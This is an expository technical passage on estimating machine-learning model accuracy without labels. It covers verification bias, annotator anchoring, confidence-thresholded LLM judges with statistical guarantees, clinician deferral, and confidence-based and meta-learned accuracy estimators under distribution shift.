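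The same happens when doctors check only a few of the negatives. For example, a model might read 1,000 scans, 100 of them from patients with a disease, and flag 80 of those 100 along with 90 scans from healthy patients. Doctors follow up all 170 flagged patients and a random 83 of the other 830, and find two missed cases among the 83. Among the patients followed up, sensitivity is 80/82, or 98 percent, but the true figure is 80 percent. Specificity is 81/171, or 47 percent, but the true figure is 90 percent. The shares of right answers among flagged scans and among cleared scans are still correct, because the selection depended only on the model's output. A predictor that uses the output as a feature would therefore forecast well.

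To recover the sensitivity, the doctors can scale the two missed cases up to 20, which gives an estimate of 80 percent. But if chance had given them one missed case, the estimate would have been 89 percent, and with three it would have been 73 percent, so corrections work badly when false negatives are few. Many studies lack the data to make a correction at all. Only seven of the 13 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry.

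*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns forecasts of neurological recovery, including for patients whose recovery nobody could observe. For these patients, it compares the model's forecasts with experts' guesses, so the standard is again agreement with people.

### Labels from people who have seen the answer

Reviewing a model's answer is quicker to organise than labelling from scratch, but people who see the answer first tend to accept it, an effect called *anchoring*. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this with 410 annotators, who marked which of 20 themes appeared in quotations from community meetings about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each of the 200 quotations, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others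 saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text that disclosed its origin, or as highlighted options.

The crowd's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 percent without suggestions and by 81 to 87 percent with them, depending on the format. GPT-4's F1 score, which here measures how well its labels match the crowd's, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the standard was labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text, even though GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. The unaided crowd found one theme, basing decisions on data, in 4 quotations, while the aided crowd found it in 19.

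The aided annotators took at least as long as the others and failed the comprehension checks about as often, so they weren't careless. The task was subjective and the annotators were crowd workers, so experts doing a clearer task might resist the suggestions more. Anchoring may also have improved some labels, since a suggestion can point out a theme that a person overlooked, but the records still no longer provide an independent check on the model.

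Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time, and reviewers who would catch every error unaided accept half of the wrong answers once they have seen the model's output. Recorded agreement will be 90 percent, so a predictor fitted to these records will overestimate accuracy by about 10 points. A calibration check on more records of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Reviewers will mark only the errors that look wrong to them, so the predictor will learn least about plausible errors. Reweighting the records can't fix this, because the labels themselves have changed.

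Selective review and anchoring can also combine. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations, annotators reviewed only the cases where their label differed from an AI judge's. They saw the judge's label and reasons, then said whether the label was acceptable. The agreement score rose from 0.79 to 0.97. Reviewing only disagreements can turn them into agreements but never the reverse, and the paper warns against treating the 0.97 as independent agreement. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own judgement, so their first labels can still be used to measure agreement.

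### A threshold with a guarantee

For some tasks, agreement with people is itself the goal. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) studied AI judges that compare two answers to the same request and predict which most people would prefer. The aim was to accept a judge's verdicts only where its confidence was high enough, and to guarantee how often people would agree with the accepted verdicts.

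If $f(x)$ is the judge's verdict on a pair $x$ and $c(x)$ its confidence, the aim is to find a threshold $\lambda$ such that

$$P\bigl(f(x)=y_{\text{human}}\mid c(x)\ge\lambda\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $y_{\text{human}}$ is the majority's preference and $\alpha$ is the disagreement rate that the user will tolerate. The researchers choose the confidence threshold $\lambda$ on a calibration set of human-labelled cases. For each candidate threshold, they count the $n$ cases with confidence at or above it and the $k$ disagreements among them.

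The observed rate $k/n$ may be low by luck, so they calculate an upper limit, the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced so few disagreements:

$$\hat R^{+}(\lambda)=\sup\bigl\{R: P(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\bigr\}$$

$\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of disagreements in $n$ independent cases, each with probability $R$ of disagreement, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the limit is too low. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1 and 12 of 200 cases are disagreements, an observed rate of 6 percent. If the true rate were 8.8 percent, the chance of 12 or fewer disagreements would be 10 percent, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The upper limit at 90 percent confidence is therefore 8.8 percent, and the threshold passes if the user tolerates a disagreement rate of 10 percent. With 15 disagreements, the observed rate is 7.5 percent, but the limit is 10.5 percent and the threshold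 fails. Even with no disagreements, it takes at least 22 cases to bring the limit below 10 percent.

Testing many thresholds and keeping the best one would raise the chance of choosing one that passed by luck. *Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this by setting the order in advance. The researchers start at a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and move down until one fails, then use the last one that passed. The procedure can end on a threshold whose true disagreement rate is too high only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test. The probability of that is at most $\delta$, however many thresholds come after it.

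The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration cases, assuming new cases come from the same source. It covers average agreement across all accepted verdicts, so agreement can be lower on some kinds of case.

### Simulated Annotators

The guarantee works with any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves few verdicts above the threshold. Jung and colleagues found that the judges' own probabilities were much too high. On AlpacaEval, a collection of answers to open-ended requests, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority 72 percent of the time, and its probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.217. The ECE was 0.215 when the model was asked to state its confidence as a number.

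Their alternative, *Simulated Annotators*, imitates a panel of people. The researchers prompt the judge five times, each time with five past preferences from a different human annotator, and ask it to predict that person's choice. They average the five probabilities for each option and use the higher average as the confidence. If the simulated annotators disagree, the two averages are closer and confidence is low. Where each case has only one human label, the five prompts use different sets of examples with majority labels.

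This reduced the ECE on AlpacaEval to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. When the researchers replaced the labels in the examples with coin tosses, the ECE still fell to 0.113. So about 85 percent of the improvement in calibration came from averaging over five varied prompts, and the rest from imitating individuals' real preferences.

To save money, the researchers arranged three judges in a *cascade*. Mistral-7B, a small open model, judges each case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case passes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and if that model's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4-turbo. The cascade gives no verdict if none of the three is confident enough. The researchers calibrate each judge on the cases that the earlier ones left undecided, and divide $\delta$ by three so that the total risk stays the same.

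They tested it on TL;DR, a collection of summaries of online posts, with 500 calibration cases, a target of 90 percent agreement and $\delta=0.1$. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold from the observed disagreement rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
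| Cascade, thresholds from the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Using the observed rate failed in about half of the runs, as expected, because the estimate is too low about as often as it is too high. The cascade met the target about as often as the theory guarantees, but gave no verdict on 44 percent of cases.

The undecided pairs were also harder for people. In a sample of real conversations with chatbots, three to five annotators judged each pair. On average, 90% of them agreed with the majority on pairs the cascade decided, compared with 82% on pairs it left undecided. With so few annotators, choosing at random would give about 70%, so people were far from unanimous on many of the undecided pairs.

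The same design works with current judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) paired JEV, a cheap service that returns only a verdict and probabilities, with GPT-6 Astra. The cascade used JEV's confidence to choose which of 1,610 pairs to send to GPT-6, and it sent 31 percent. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41 percent as much. Choosing the confidence threshold for sending pairs from a confidence bound instead of the observed rate reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45 percent to about 5 percent.

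### When agreement doesn't rise with confidence

A confidence threshold is useful only if people agree more with verdicts above it than with those below. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) object in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that Jung and colleagues assume this without establishing it. With GPT-4 as judge, they found that agreement sometimes fell as confidence rose, whether confidence was measured by the judge's own probability or by Simulated Annotators. With the smaller Llama3-8B as judge, raising the threshold on Simulated Annotators sometimes lowered agreement with people on the accepted verdicts.

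Their remedy is to learn the confidence score from agreement records. They prompt the judge with every possible subset of each simulated annotator's five examples, which gives 31 prompts per annotator and 155 in all. The resulting probabilities are the features of a small neural network. In training, the network receives pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, and a penalty unless it scores the agreement higher by a margin $\gamma$:

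$$\ell_\gamma=\mathbb{1}\bigl(C(s_i)<C(s_j)+\gamma\bigr)$$

$C$ is the network's score, $s_i$ holds the features of the agreement, and $s_j$ holds those of the disagreement. A larger margin $\gamma$ forces a clearer separation but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the procedure adjusts $\gamma$ during training. In practice, it uses a smooth version of this penalty.

The learned score separated agreements from disagreements better on all four datasets. With Llama3-70B as judge, its AUROC on AlpacaEval was 0.70, compared with 0.62 for Simulated Annotators. Jin and colleagues then used both scores in a cascade of three open models, with a target of 85 percent agreement, $\delta=0.1$ and 500 calibration cases.

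| Dataset | Coverage, Simulated Annotators | Runs that met the target | Coverage, learned score | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless replies) | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The learned score improved both measures on all four datasets but still fell short of the promised 90 percent on two. With a different cascade, it fell short on all four. It also needs about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset and 155 runs of the judge per case instead of five.

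The objection applies more to coverage than to the guarantee. The argument for fixed-sequence testing doesn't require agreement to rise with confidence. If agreement dips at a high threshold, the procedure stops early and accepts fewer verdicts than it could have. Dips alone therefore can't explain why so many runs missed the target. Chance variation in the test samples may explain some of the misses, since a run counts as a miss if agreement in its sample falls just below 85 percent, even when the true rate is higher.

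For more recent judges, the relationship between confidence and agreement with people is clearer but still uneven. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026), GPT-5 and two people decided which of two stories was closer to a third. GPT-5 agreed with the people 81 percent of the time, and the people agreed with each other 86 percent of the time. GPT-5's agreement with the people was 92.8 percent when it rated its confidence 5 out of 5, and near chance when it gave a 2 or 3. At 4, agreement was near chance on the cases where the people were confident. The sample was only 100 sets of stories.

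Li and colleagues found that high confidence is particularly misleading in some cases. JEV's confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.84 when the right and wrong answers had similar styles, but 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. On long prose with no reference text, every language-model judge they tested was confident but performed near chance.

### Translation scores and deferral to clinicians

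Researchers in machine translation were training predictors on human judgements long before AI judges existed. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so they asked people to score the output. They then fitted a model to predict the score from the source sentence and the translation, a task known as *quality estimation*. In 2012, the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation made it an annual competition. Professional translators had rated on a five-point scale how much editing each translation needed, and the baseline system predicted their ratings from 17 features, such as sentence length. In 2025, the organisers merged the competition with one for metrics that compare translations with human references.

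Hospitals also use past human judgements to decide whether a clinician or an AI system should make the diagnosis. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built CoDoC for this. It uses the AI system's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis from each past case to estimate at which scores the clinician is right more often than the system. It defers to the clinician at those scores. The confirmed diagnoses let CoDoC distinguish the system's errors from the clinician's, which is impossible with only a record of whether the two agreed. On past data from British breast screening, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25 percent compared with the standard procedure of two readers and an arbiter, without missing more cancers.

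Recent work applies the same idea to language models. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that classified 71.5 percent of clinical notes correctly. An added verification step accepted 72.3 percent of the system's outputs, and 84.4 percent of those were right. About six in ten of the outputs that the verification step sent for review were wrong, so clinicians would spend most of their review time on real errors.

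The benefit depends on how clinicians respond when the system declines to answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) compared how clinicians did when they worked alone, when they saw an AI system's inaccurate predictions, and when they were told the system had withheld its prediction. Withholding reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall, but it increased false negatives. A deferral rule fitted to clinicians' unaided judgements may therefore overestimate how well they will do on the cases it defers to them.

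## How is the accuracy of a whole unlabelled batch estimated?

A hospital deciding whether to use an AI system in a new department needs to know what share of that department's scans the system would get right. Most estimators of this share use a labelled source set, an unlabelled target batch and the base model's outputs on both.

In the formulas below, $c(x)$ is a classifier's confidence on input $x$, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. The mean confidence is $\bar c_S$ over the source inputs and $\bar c_T$ over the target inputs, and $A_S$ is the accuracy on the source data.

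### Three estimates from confidence

*Average confidence* takes the base model's probabilities at face value and averages them over the $m$ inputs in the batch:

$$\hat A_{\text{AC}}=\bar c_T=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}c(x_i)$$

*Difference of confidences* (DoC) starts from the known source accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

$$\hat A_{\text{DoC}}=A_S-(\bar c_S-\bar c_T)$$

*Average Thresholded Confidence* (ATC) counts inputs instead of averaging. Engineers choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of source inputs with confidence above it equals the source accuracy. The estimate is the share of target inputs above the same threshold:

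$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\bigl[c(x_i^S)>t\bigr]=A_S,\qquad \hat A_{\text{ATC}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb 1\bigl[c(x_i^T)>t\bigr]$$

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced ATC in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They also tried it with negative entropy instead of the highest probability, which reflects how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Their printed formulas for average confidence and DoC mistakenly present mean confidence as an estimate of error rather than accuracy.

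Suppose a classifier has 80 percent accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.90 on the source data. On a new batch, its mean confidence is 0.84. The threshold is fitted so that 20 percent of source inputs fall below it, matching the error rate. In the new batch, 35 percent of inputs fall below it.

| Estimator | Calculation | Estimate | Exact if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.84 | 84% | the classifier is no longer overconfident on average |
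| DoC | 80 − (90 − 84) | 74% | it is still overconfident by 10 points |
| ATC | 100 − 35 | 65% | right answers below the threshold balance wrong answers above it |

Average confidence predicts that the classifier will be more accurate on the new batch than it was on the source data, even though it is less confident on the new batch. This happens because the classifier was already overconfident by 10 points on the source data, and average confidence doesn't correct for that. DoC corrects for it by subtracting those 10 points from the average confidence on the new batch.

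ATC gives a lower figure than DoC because it depends only on whether an input's confidence crosses the threshold, not on how far it falls. Suppose confidence takes only two values, one above the threshold and one below, which must be 0.98 and 0.58 to fit the figures in the example. Each input that moves from the upper group to the lower one reduces the sum of the confidences by 0.4 but reduces the number of inputs above the threshold by 1. The lower group has grown by 15 percent of the batch, so the mean confidence falls by 6 points and ATC's estimate falls by 15.

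The true accuracy depends on how often the classifier is right within each group. Suppose that on the source data it was right on 90 percent of the upper group and 40 percent of the lower. Wrong answers above the threshold and right answers below it then each made up 8 percent of the source data, so they cancelled out. If the same rates hold in the new batch, wrong answers above the threshold make up 6.5 percent of it and right answers below it make up 14 percent, so the true accuracy is 72.5 percent and ATC's estimate is 7.5 points too low. But if the new inputs are also harder within each group, the true accuracy is lower and ATC may be the closest of the three, as it usually was in Garg and colleagues' tests on shifted data.

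### Reweighting the source data

Engineers can also change the mix of the source data to match the new batch. They give each labelled source input a weight and calculate the weighted accuracy:

$$\hat A_{w}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\mathbb 1\bigl[f(x_i)=y_i\bigr],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's answer, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $p_T(x)$ and $p_S(x)$ measure how common an input like $x$ is in the target and source data. If warehouse reports make up 10 percent of the source data and 25 percent of the target data, each warehouse report in the source data counts 2.5 times. This weighting is correct under covariate shift, where the correct label for each input stays the same.

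The ratio is hard to estimate for inputs as detailed as images. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the common alternative of calculating the weights from a few slices of the data that matter for the model's errors. Garg and colleagues used bands of confidence as the slices. Each band's weight is then its share of the target data divided by its share of the source data, and the formula reduces to the binning predictor described earlier. For the two-group batch above, this predictor gives 72.5 percent.

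For label shift, the weights are $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$, the ratio of each label's frequency in the target data to its frequency in the source data. The target labels are unknown, but their mix can be estimated from the classifier's outputs. Suppose a model flags 90 percent of head scans with bleeding and 20 percent of those without, and in a new department it flags 23.5 percent of all scans. If a share $\pi$ of the new scans show bleeding, then $0.9\pi+0.2(1-\pi)=0.235$, so $\pi$ is 5 percent. The model is right on 90 percent of scans with bleeding and 80 percent of those without, so its forecast accuracy is 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 80, or 80.5 percent. In an emergency department where 30 percent of scans show bleeding, it would be 83 percent.

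### Disagreement between copies

Another estimator requires no confidence scores and no source labels beyond those used in training. Engineers train a second copy of the classifier, $f'$, on the same data but with a different random starting point or order of examples. The share of target inputs on which the two copies agree is the estimate:

$$\hat A_{\text{agree}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb 1\bigl[f(x_i)=f'(x_i)\bigr]$$

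As with agreement between a model and a person, shared mistakes can make this estimate too high. The estimate is exact if, on the inputs the second copy gets wrong, the first is right as often as it gives the same wrong answer.

Copies of a model trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, tried to avoid this by training a group of models in rounds. In each round, they marked an input as a probable error if most of the group disagreed with the base model on it, and gave it a substitute label different from the base model's answer. They then trained a new group on these labels too. The substitute labels don't all have to be right, because the new group only has to keep disagreeing with the base model on those inputs while it finds further errors. The estimated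 accuracy is the share of inputs left unmarked. The method also identifies which answers are probably wrong, but it requires repeated training for every new batch.

### The spread of predictions over classes

A classifier can be confident on every input and still have low accuracy, for example if it is sure that every photograph in a varied collection shows a dog. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, observed that this pattern is common when images differ from the training data. The classifier's internal representations of the images collapse into a few clusters, so it assigns most of the images to a few classes.

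They measured confidence and spread together with the *nuclear norm*. The probabilities for $m$ inputs and $k$ classes form a matrix $P$ with one row per input. Its nuclear norm $\lVert P\rVert_*$ is the sum of its singular values, which measure how much the matrix varies along independent directions. The researchers divide it by its largest possible value:

$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(m,k)\cdot m}}$$

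The simplest case has four inputs and two classes.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Normalised nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, two inputs in each class | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Certain, all four in one class | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 50:50 on every input | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Unlike average confidence, the nuclear norm distinguishes the first two rows. Engineers must still convert the score to an accuracy, because 0.71 doesn't mean 71 percent accuracy. To do this, they fit a line to labelled batches with different degrees of shift. Deng, Suh and colleagues used 95 versions of a standard image collection, with 19 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths each.

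*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures of this kind by how well such a line fits. The nuclear norm had the highest average $R^2$, at 0.98, compared with 0.89 for ATC and 0.86 for average confidence. A high $R^2$ means that the score tracks accuracy closely after the line is fitted, which is a weaker result than a low estimation error without fitting a line.

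An uneven batch can also lower the nuclear norm, even when the classifier is accurate. If most of the photographs really show dogs, a good classifier will put most of them in one class. In the 2025 tests, the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, while average confidence and DoC still tracked accuracy well.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes an estimator that compares the predictions with the mix of labels in the training data. Most of the estimator's errors stayed below 10 points as the mix of predicted classes changed, while average confidence was more sensitive to the change. The comparison makes sense only if the true mix in the field is similar to the training mix.

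### When average confidence is sound

Researchers long treated average confidence as a naive baseline that a new method should beat. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, worked out when it can be trusted. The condition is calibration on the target data, so that among new inputs with confidence $s$, a fraction $s$ of the answers are right. If $p_T(s)$ describes how often each confidence value occurs in the target data, then

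$$E[c]=\int s\,p_T(s)\,ds=\int P(\text{right}\mid c=s)\,p_T(s)\,ds=P(\text{right})$$

The first step is the definition of an average, the second uses calibration, and the third sums the probability of being right over all confidence values. Average confidence is therefore an unbiased estimate of accuracy, so its errors average out to zero over many batches. Its variance is at most $1/(4m)$ for a batch of $m$ inputs, so larger batches give more precise estimates. For 500 inputs, the standard deviation is at most 2.2 percentage points.

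Calibration also provides an interval for the accuracy of a particular batch. If each answer is right with probability equal to its confidence, independently of the others, the number of right answers follows a *Poisson binomial distribution*, like the number of heads from coins with different biases. Suppose the example batch has 500 inputs, 325 with confidence 0.98 and 175 with confidence 0.58. If these values are calibrated, the standard deviation of the batch accuracy is 1.4 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 81 to 87 percent. Kivimäki and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated calibrated data, with 10,000 trials for each of several batch sizes, and the intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time.

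The interval accounts for chance variation but not miscalibration. If the classifier in the example is still overconfident by 10 points, its true accuracy is near 74 percent, and the interval from 81 to 87 percent does not contain it.

When a classifier is calibrated on the source data, its source accuracy equals its mean source confidence, so DoC and average confidence give the same estimate. Otherwise, DoC is closer whenever the miscalibration keeps its direction and remains more than half as large as on the source data. In the example, DoC is closer if the true accuracy is below 79 percent, halfway between the two estimates. If overconfidence falls from 10 points to 8, average confidence is off by 8 points and DoC by only 2. Kivimäki and colleagues write that DoC can do better only if the overconfidence (or underconfidence) grows, which is stricter than necessary.

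Calibrating a classifier on the source data doesn't guarantee that it will be calibrated on the target data. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated a covariate shift in which the share of hard inputs rose from 20 to 60 percent. In one version, the true boundary between the classes was a curve that logistic regression can't represent. Recalibrated logistic regression had a calibration error of 0.1 points on the source mix, but on the hardest mix its accuracy fell from 80 to 52 percent and its average confidence was off by 27 points. More flexible models stayed close to calibrated, most with errors between 1 and 2 points. Across all models and mixes, the correlation between calibration error and the estimation error of recalibrated average confidence was at least 0.98, so the quality of the estimate depended largely on whether the classifier stayed calibrated after the shift.

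### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy can be a poor guide when one class is rare. If 3 percent of scans show a disease, a model that never finds it has 97 percent accuracy. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, *recall* is the share of positive cases that the model flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) showed how to estimate all of these without labels.

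Their method uses $s_i$, the calibrated probability that input $i$ is positive. A flagged input with $s_i=0.7$ counts as 0.7 of a true positive and 0.3 of a false positive. An unflagged input with $s_i=0.05$ counts as 0.05 of a missed positive. If $I_+$ is the set of $n_+$ flagged inputs, the estimates are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_{i\in I_+}s_i}{n_+},\qquad \text{recall}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\in I_+}s_i}{\sum_{i}s_i},\qquad F_1\approx\frac{2\sum_{i\in I_+}s_i}{\sum_{i}s_i+n_+}$$

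Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 scans with a mean probability of 0.7, and the other 800 have a mean probability of 0.05. The expected counts are 140 true positives, 60 false positives, 40 missed positives and 760 correctly cleared scans. Estimated accuracy is 90 percent, precision 70 percent, recall 78 percent (140/180) and F1 74 percent.

The formulas for recall and F1 are approximations because the number of positives in the denominator is uncertain. In simulations, the average difference from the exact expected value was already below 0.1 points for batches of 100. For small batches, or when users want an interval, the method calculates the whole distribution of each measure.

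All of these estimates depend on calibration, but poor calibration doesn't affect them equally. On shifted records from an online tutoring system, one model's calibration error rose from 0.3 to 32 points. The accuracy estimate was off by 32 points and the precision estimate by 38, but the recall estimate was off by only 0.1. An organisation that checks one of these estimates and finds it accurate can't assume that the others are.

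### Learning from earlier batches

Most of the estimators so far need labels from only one source dataset. If an organisation has labelled many batches in the past, it can treat each batch as a training example and learn how a batch's features relate to its accuracy. The full version of DoC does this with many artificially corrupted datasets, fitting a regression that predicts accuracy from the fall in confidence.

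*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models that are given a new task through a few worked examples in the prompt. The study used 42,360 records, each giving a model's accuracy on a task with a particular prompt. The models were two sizes each of OPT and LLaMA, early open models from Meta that are very weak by current standards.

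For each record, the researchers sorted the model's confidence scores over all the task's questions and took 20 or 100 evenly spaced values from the sorted list. This *confidence profile* preserves the shape of the distribution, which a mean would lose. For multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all the options. For free-text answers, it came from the probabilities of the words. They then trained a meta-model to predict accuracy from the profile and tested it on tasks absent from its training data.

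The table shows the average estimation error, in points, for four of the twelve combinations of model and task collection. MMLU is a set of exams in many subjects. CrossFit is a more varied collection, and the table covers only its multiple-choice tasks. The meta-model is a gradient boosting machine.

| Model and tasks | Meta-model | Mean accuracy on other tasks | Average confidence | Same, after temperature scaling | ATC |
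|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, CrossFit | 2.6 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 37.6 |
| OPT-6.7B, MMLU | 3.8 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 24.5 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 5.0 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| LLaMA-13B, CrossFit | 11.5 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 14.0 | 24.1 |

The meta-model beat every baseline in eight of the twelve combinations. Three of the other four were on MMLU, where predicting the average accuracy on other tasks gave a better estimate. OPT-6.7B answered about 27 percent of these four-option questions correctly, and its accuracy varied little between subjects, so that average was hard to improve on. ATC was off by at least 20 points in every combination, probably because a threshold fitted on one task transfers poorly to another.

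On average, the meta-model's estimates were as good as those from labelling 40 examples per task. That is a modest saving in labelling, since at 30 percent accuracy an estimate from 40 examples is off by about 6 points on average. Using more unlabelled questions reduced the error, in one setting from 3.9 points with 200 questions to 2.6 points with 1,000. The estimates were too coarse for choosing between prompts. Picking the prompt with the highest forecast achieved only about 16 percent of the gain available from the best prompt.

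Fu and colleagues' meta-model needs a history of labelled tasks for each language model. *Learning to Evaluate* describes MetaEvaluator, which also covers models released after its own training. The paper tests it on image classifiers and on language models that translate questions into database queries. Its inputs are distances rather than confidence scores. They measure how far the new batch is from the base model's training data, using numerical representations of both. The first distance compares their overall mean and spread, the second gives weight to rare examples, and the third captures shifts in particular directions.

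A small neural network converts these distances to an accuracy. All base models share most of its weights, but it also takes a *context vector* of 512 numbers specific to each model. Training alternates between adjusting the context vector of each model in a reference pool, with the shared weights fixed, and adjusting the shared weights. To forecast a new model's accuracy on unlabelled data, the engineers first run it on labelled batches and fit only its context vector, which takes a minute or two.

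The researchers generated 5.9 million synthetic training queries and images for less than $1,000. On models outside the reference pool, the average estimation error was 3.7 points for database queries and 3.8 for images, compared with 9.6 and 9.7 for the best competing methods. For five language models available only through their text outputs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the average error was 4.7 points, compared with 10.9 for the next best method. Averaging the new model's accuracy on the labelled datasets that were most similar by the same distances gave errors of nearly 10 points, so most of the advantage came from what the network had learned across models.

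MetaEvaluator still needs labels to fit each new context vector, and its error depends on how well its training covers the new case. The error was 3.1 points when the reference pool contained at least three-quarters of the tested architectures, and 7.5 points when it contained less than a quarter. Cutting the synthetic data's coverage to a quarter or less raised the error to 6.8 points. The forecast for a given model depends only on distances, so two batches at the same distances get the same forecast even if the model is much less accurate on one of them.

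## What must be assumed when the inputs change?

Two batches can contain the same mix of inputs and get the same outputs from a base model, yet have different correct labels. An estimator that doesn't use those labels gives both batches the same forecast, so if the model's accuracy differs between them, the forecast is wrong for at least one. Justifying a forecast therefore requires an assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

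### One batch, two accuracies

Suppose there are two kinds of input, A and B, and every input has the label 1 or 0. In the source data, A and B are equally common, and the label is 1 for 90 percent of A inputs and 20 percent of B inputs. A classifier answers 1 on every A and 0 on every B, so it is right on 90 percent of A and 80 percent of B, or 85 percent overall. In a new, unlabelled batch, A makes up 70 percent of the inputs.

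Under covariate shift, the right label for a given input is the same as before, so the classifier is still right on 90 percent of A and 80 percent of B. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80, or 87 percent.

Under label shift, the inputs that belong to each label look the same as before. In the source data, 9/11 of the inputs with label 1 are A, and 1/9 of those with label 0. If a share $\pi$ of the new inputs has label 1, then

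$$\tfrac{9}{11}\,\pi+\tfrac{1}{9}\,(1-\pi)=0.7$$

which gives a $\pi$ of 83.3 percent. The classifier is right on 9/11 of the inputs with label 1 and 8/9 of those with label 0, so its accuracy is 83 percent.

| | Source | Target, covariate shift | Target, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Share with label 1 | 55% | 69% | 83.3% |
| Right on A | 90% | 90% | 97.3% |
| Right on B | 80% | 80% | 49.5% |
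| Accuracy | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The two assumptions differ mainly in what they imply about B. Under label shift, the label 1 becomes more common among both kinds of input, and the classifier never predicts 1 for B. More unlabelled inputs would not show which assumption holds, because the share of A is 70 percent under both. An organisation could rule out covariate shift if it knew from other records that about 83 percent of the new cases have label 1.

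Unlabelled inputs can sometimes refute an assumption. Label shift can produce any share of A from 11 to 82 percent, so a batch with 90 percent A would rule out label shift. A share of 70 percent wouldn't confirm it, because more complicated shifts could produce the same share. Without any assumption, the classifier's accuracy on the new batch could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

### The impossibility result

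Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this in their Proposition 1. Even if we know the distribution of inputs and labels in the source data exactly, and how common each input is in the target data, we can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if our assumptions about the shift leave just one possible $P(y\mid x)$ for the target data. Here $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of each label given the input.

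One half of the proof is simple. If only one labelling fits the evidence, the estimator can calculate the accuracy by comparing the classifier's answers with that labelling.

For the other half, suppose two different labellings fit. We can construct a classifier that, on each input where they differ, gives a label that is more likely under the second labelling than under the first. This classifier is more accurate if the second labelling is true than if the first is. But the evidence is the same in both cases, so any method returns the same accuracy estimate, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

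Estimating accuracy for every possible classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the target data, but it may be easier for a particular classifier. If the classifier above were right on 93 percent of the new A inputs and 73 percent of the new B inputs, its accuracy would be 87 percent, the same as under covariate shift, even though the labels differ.

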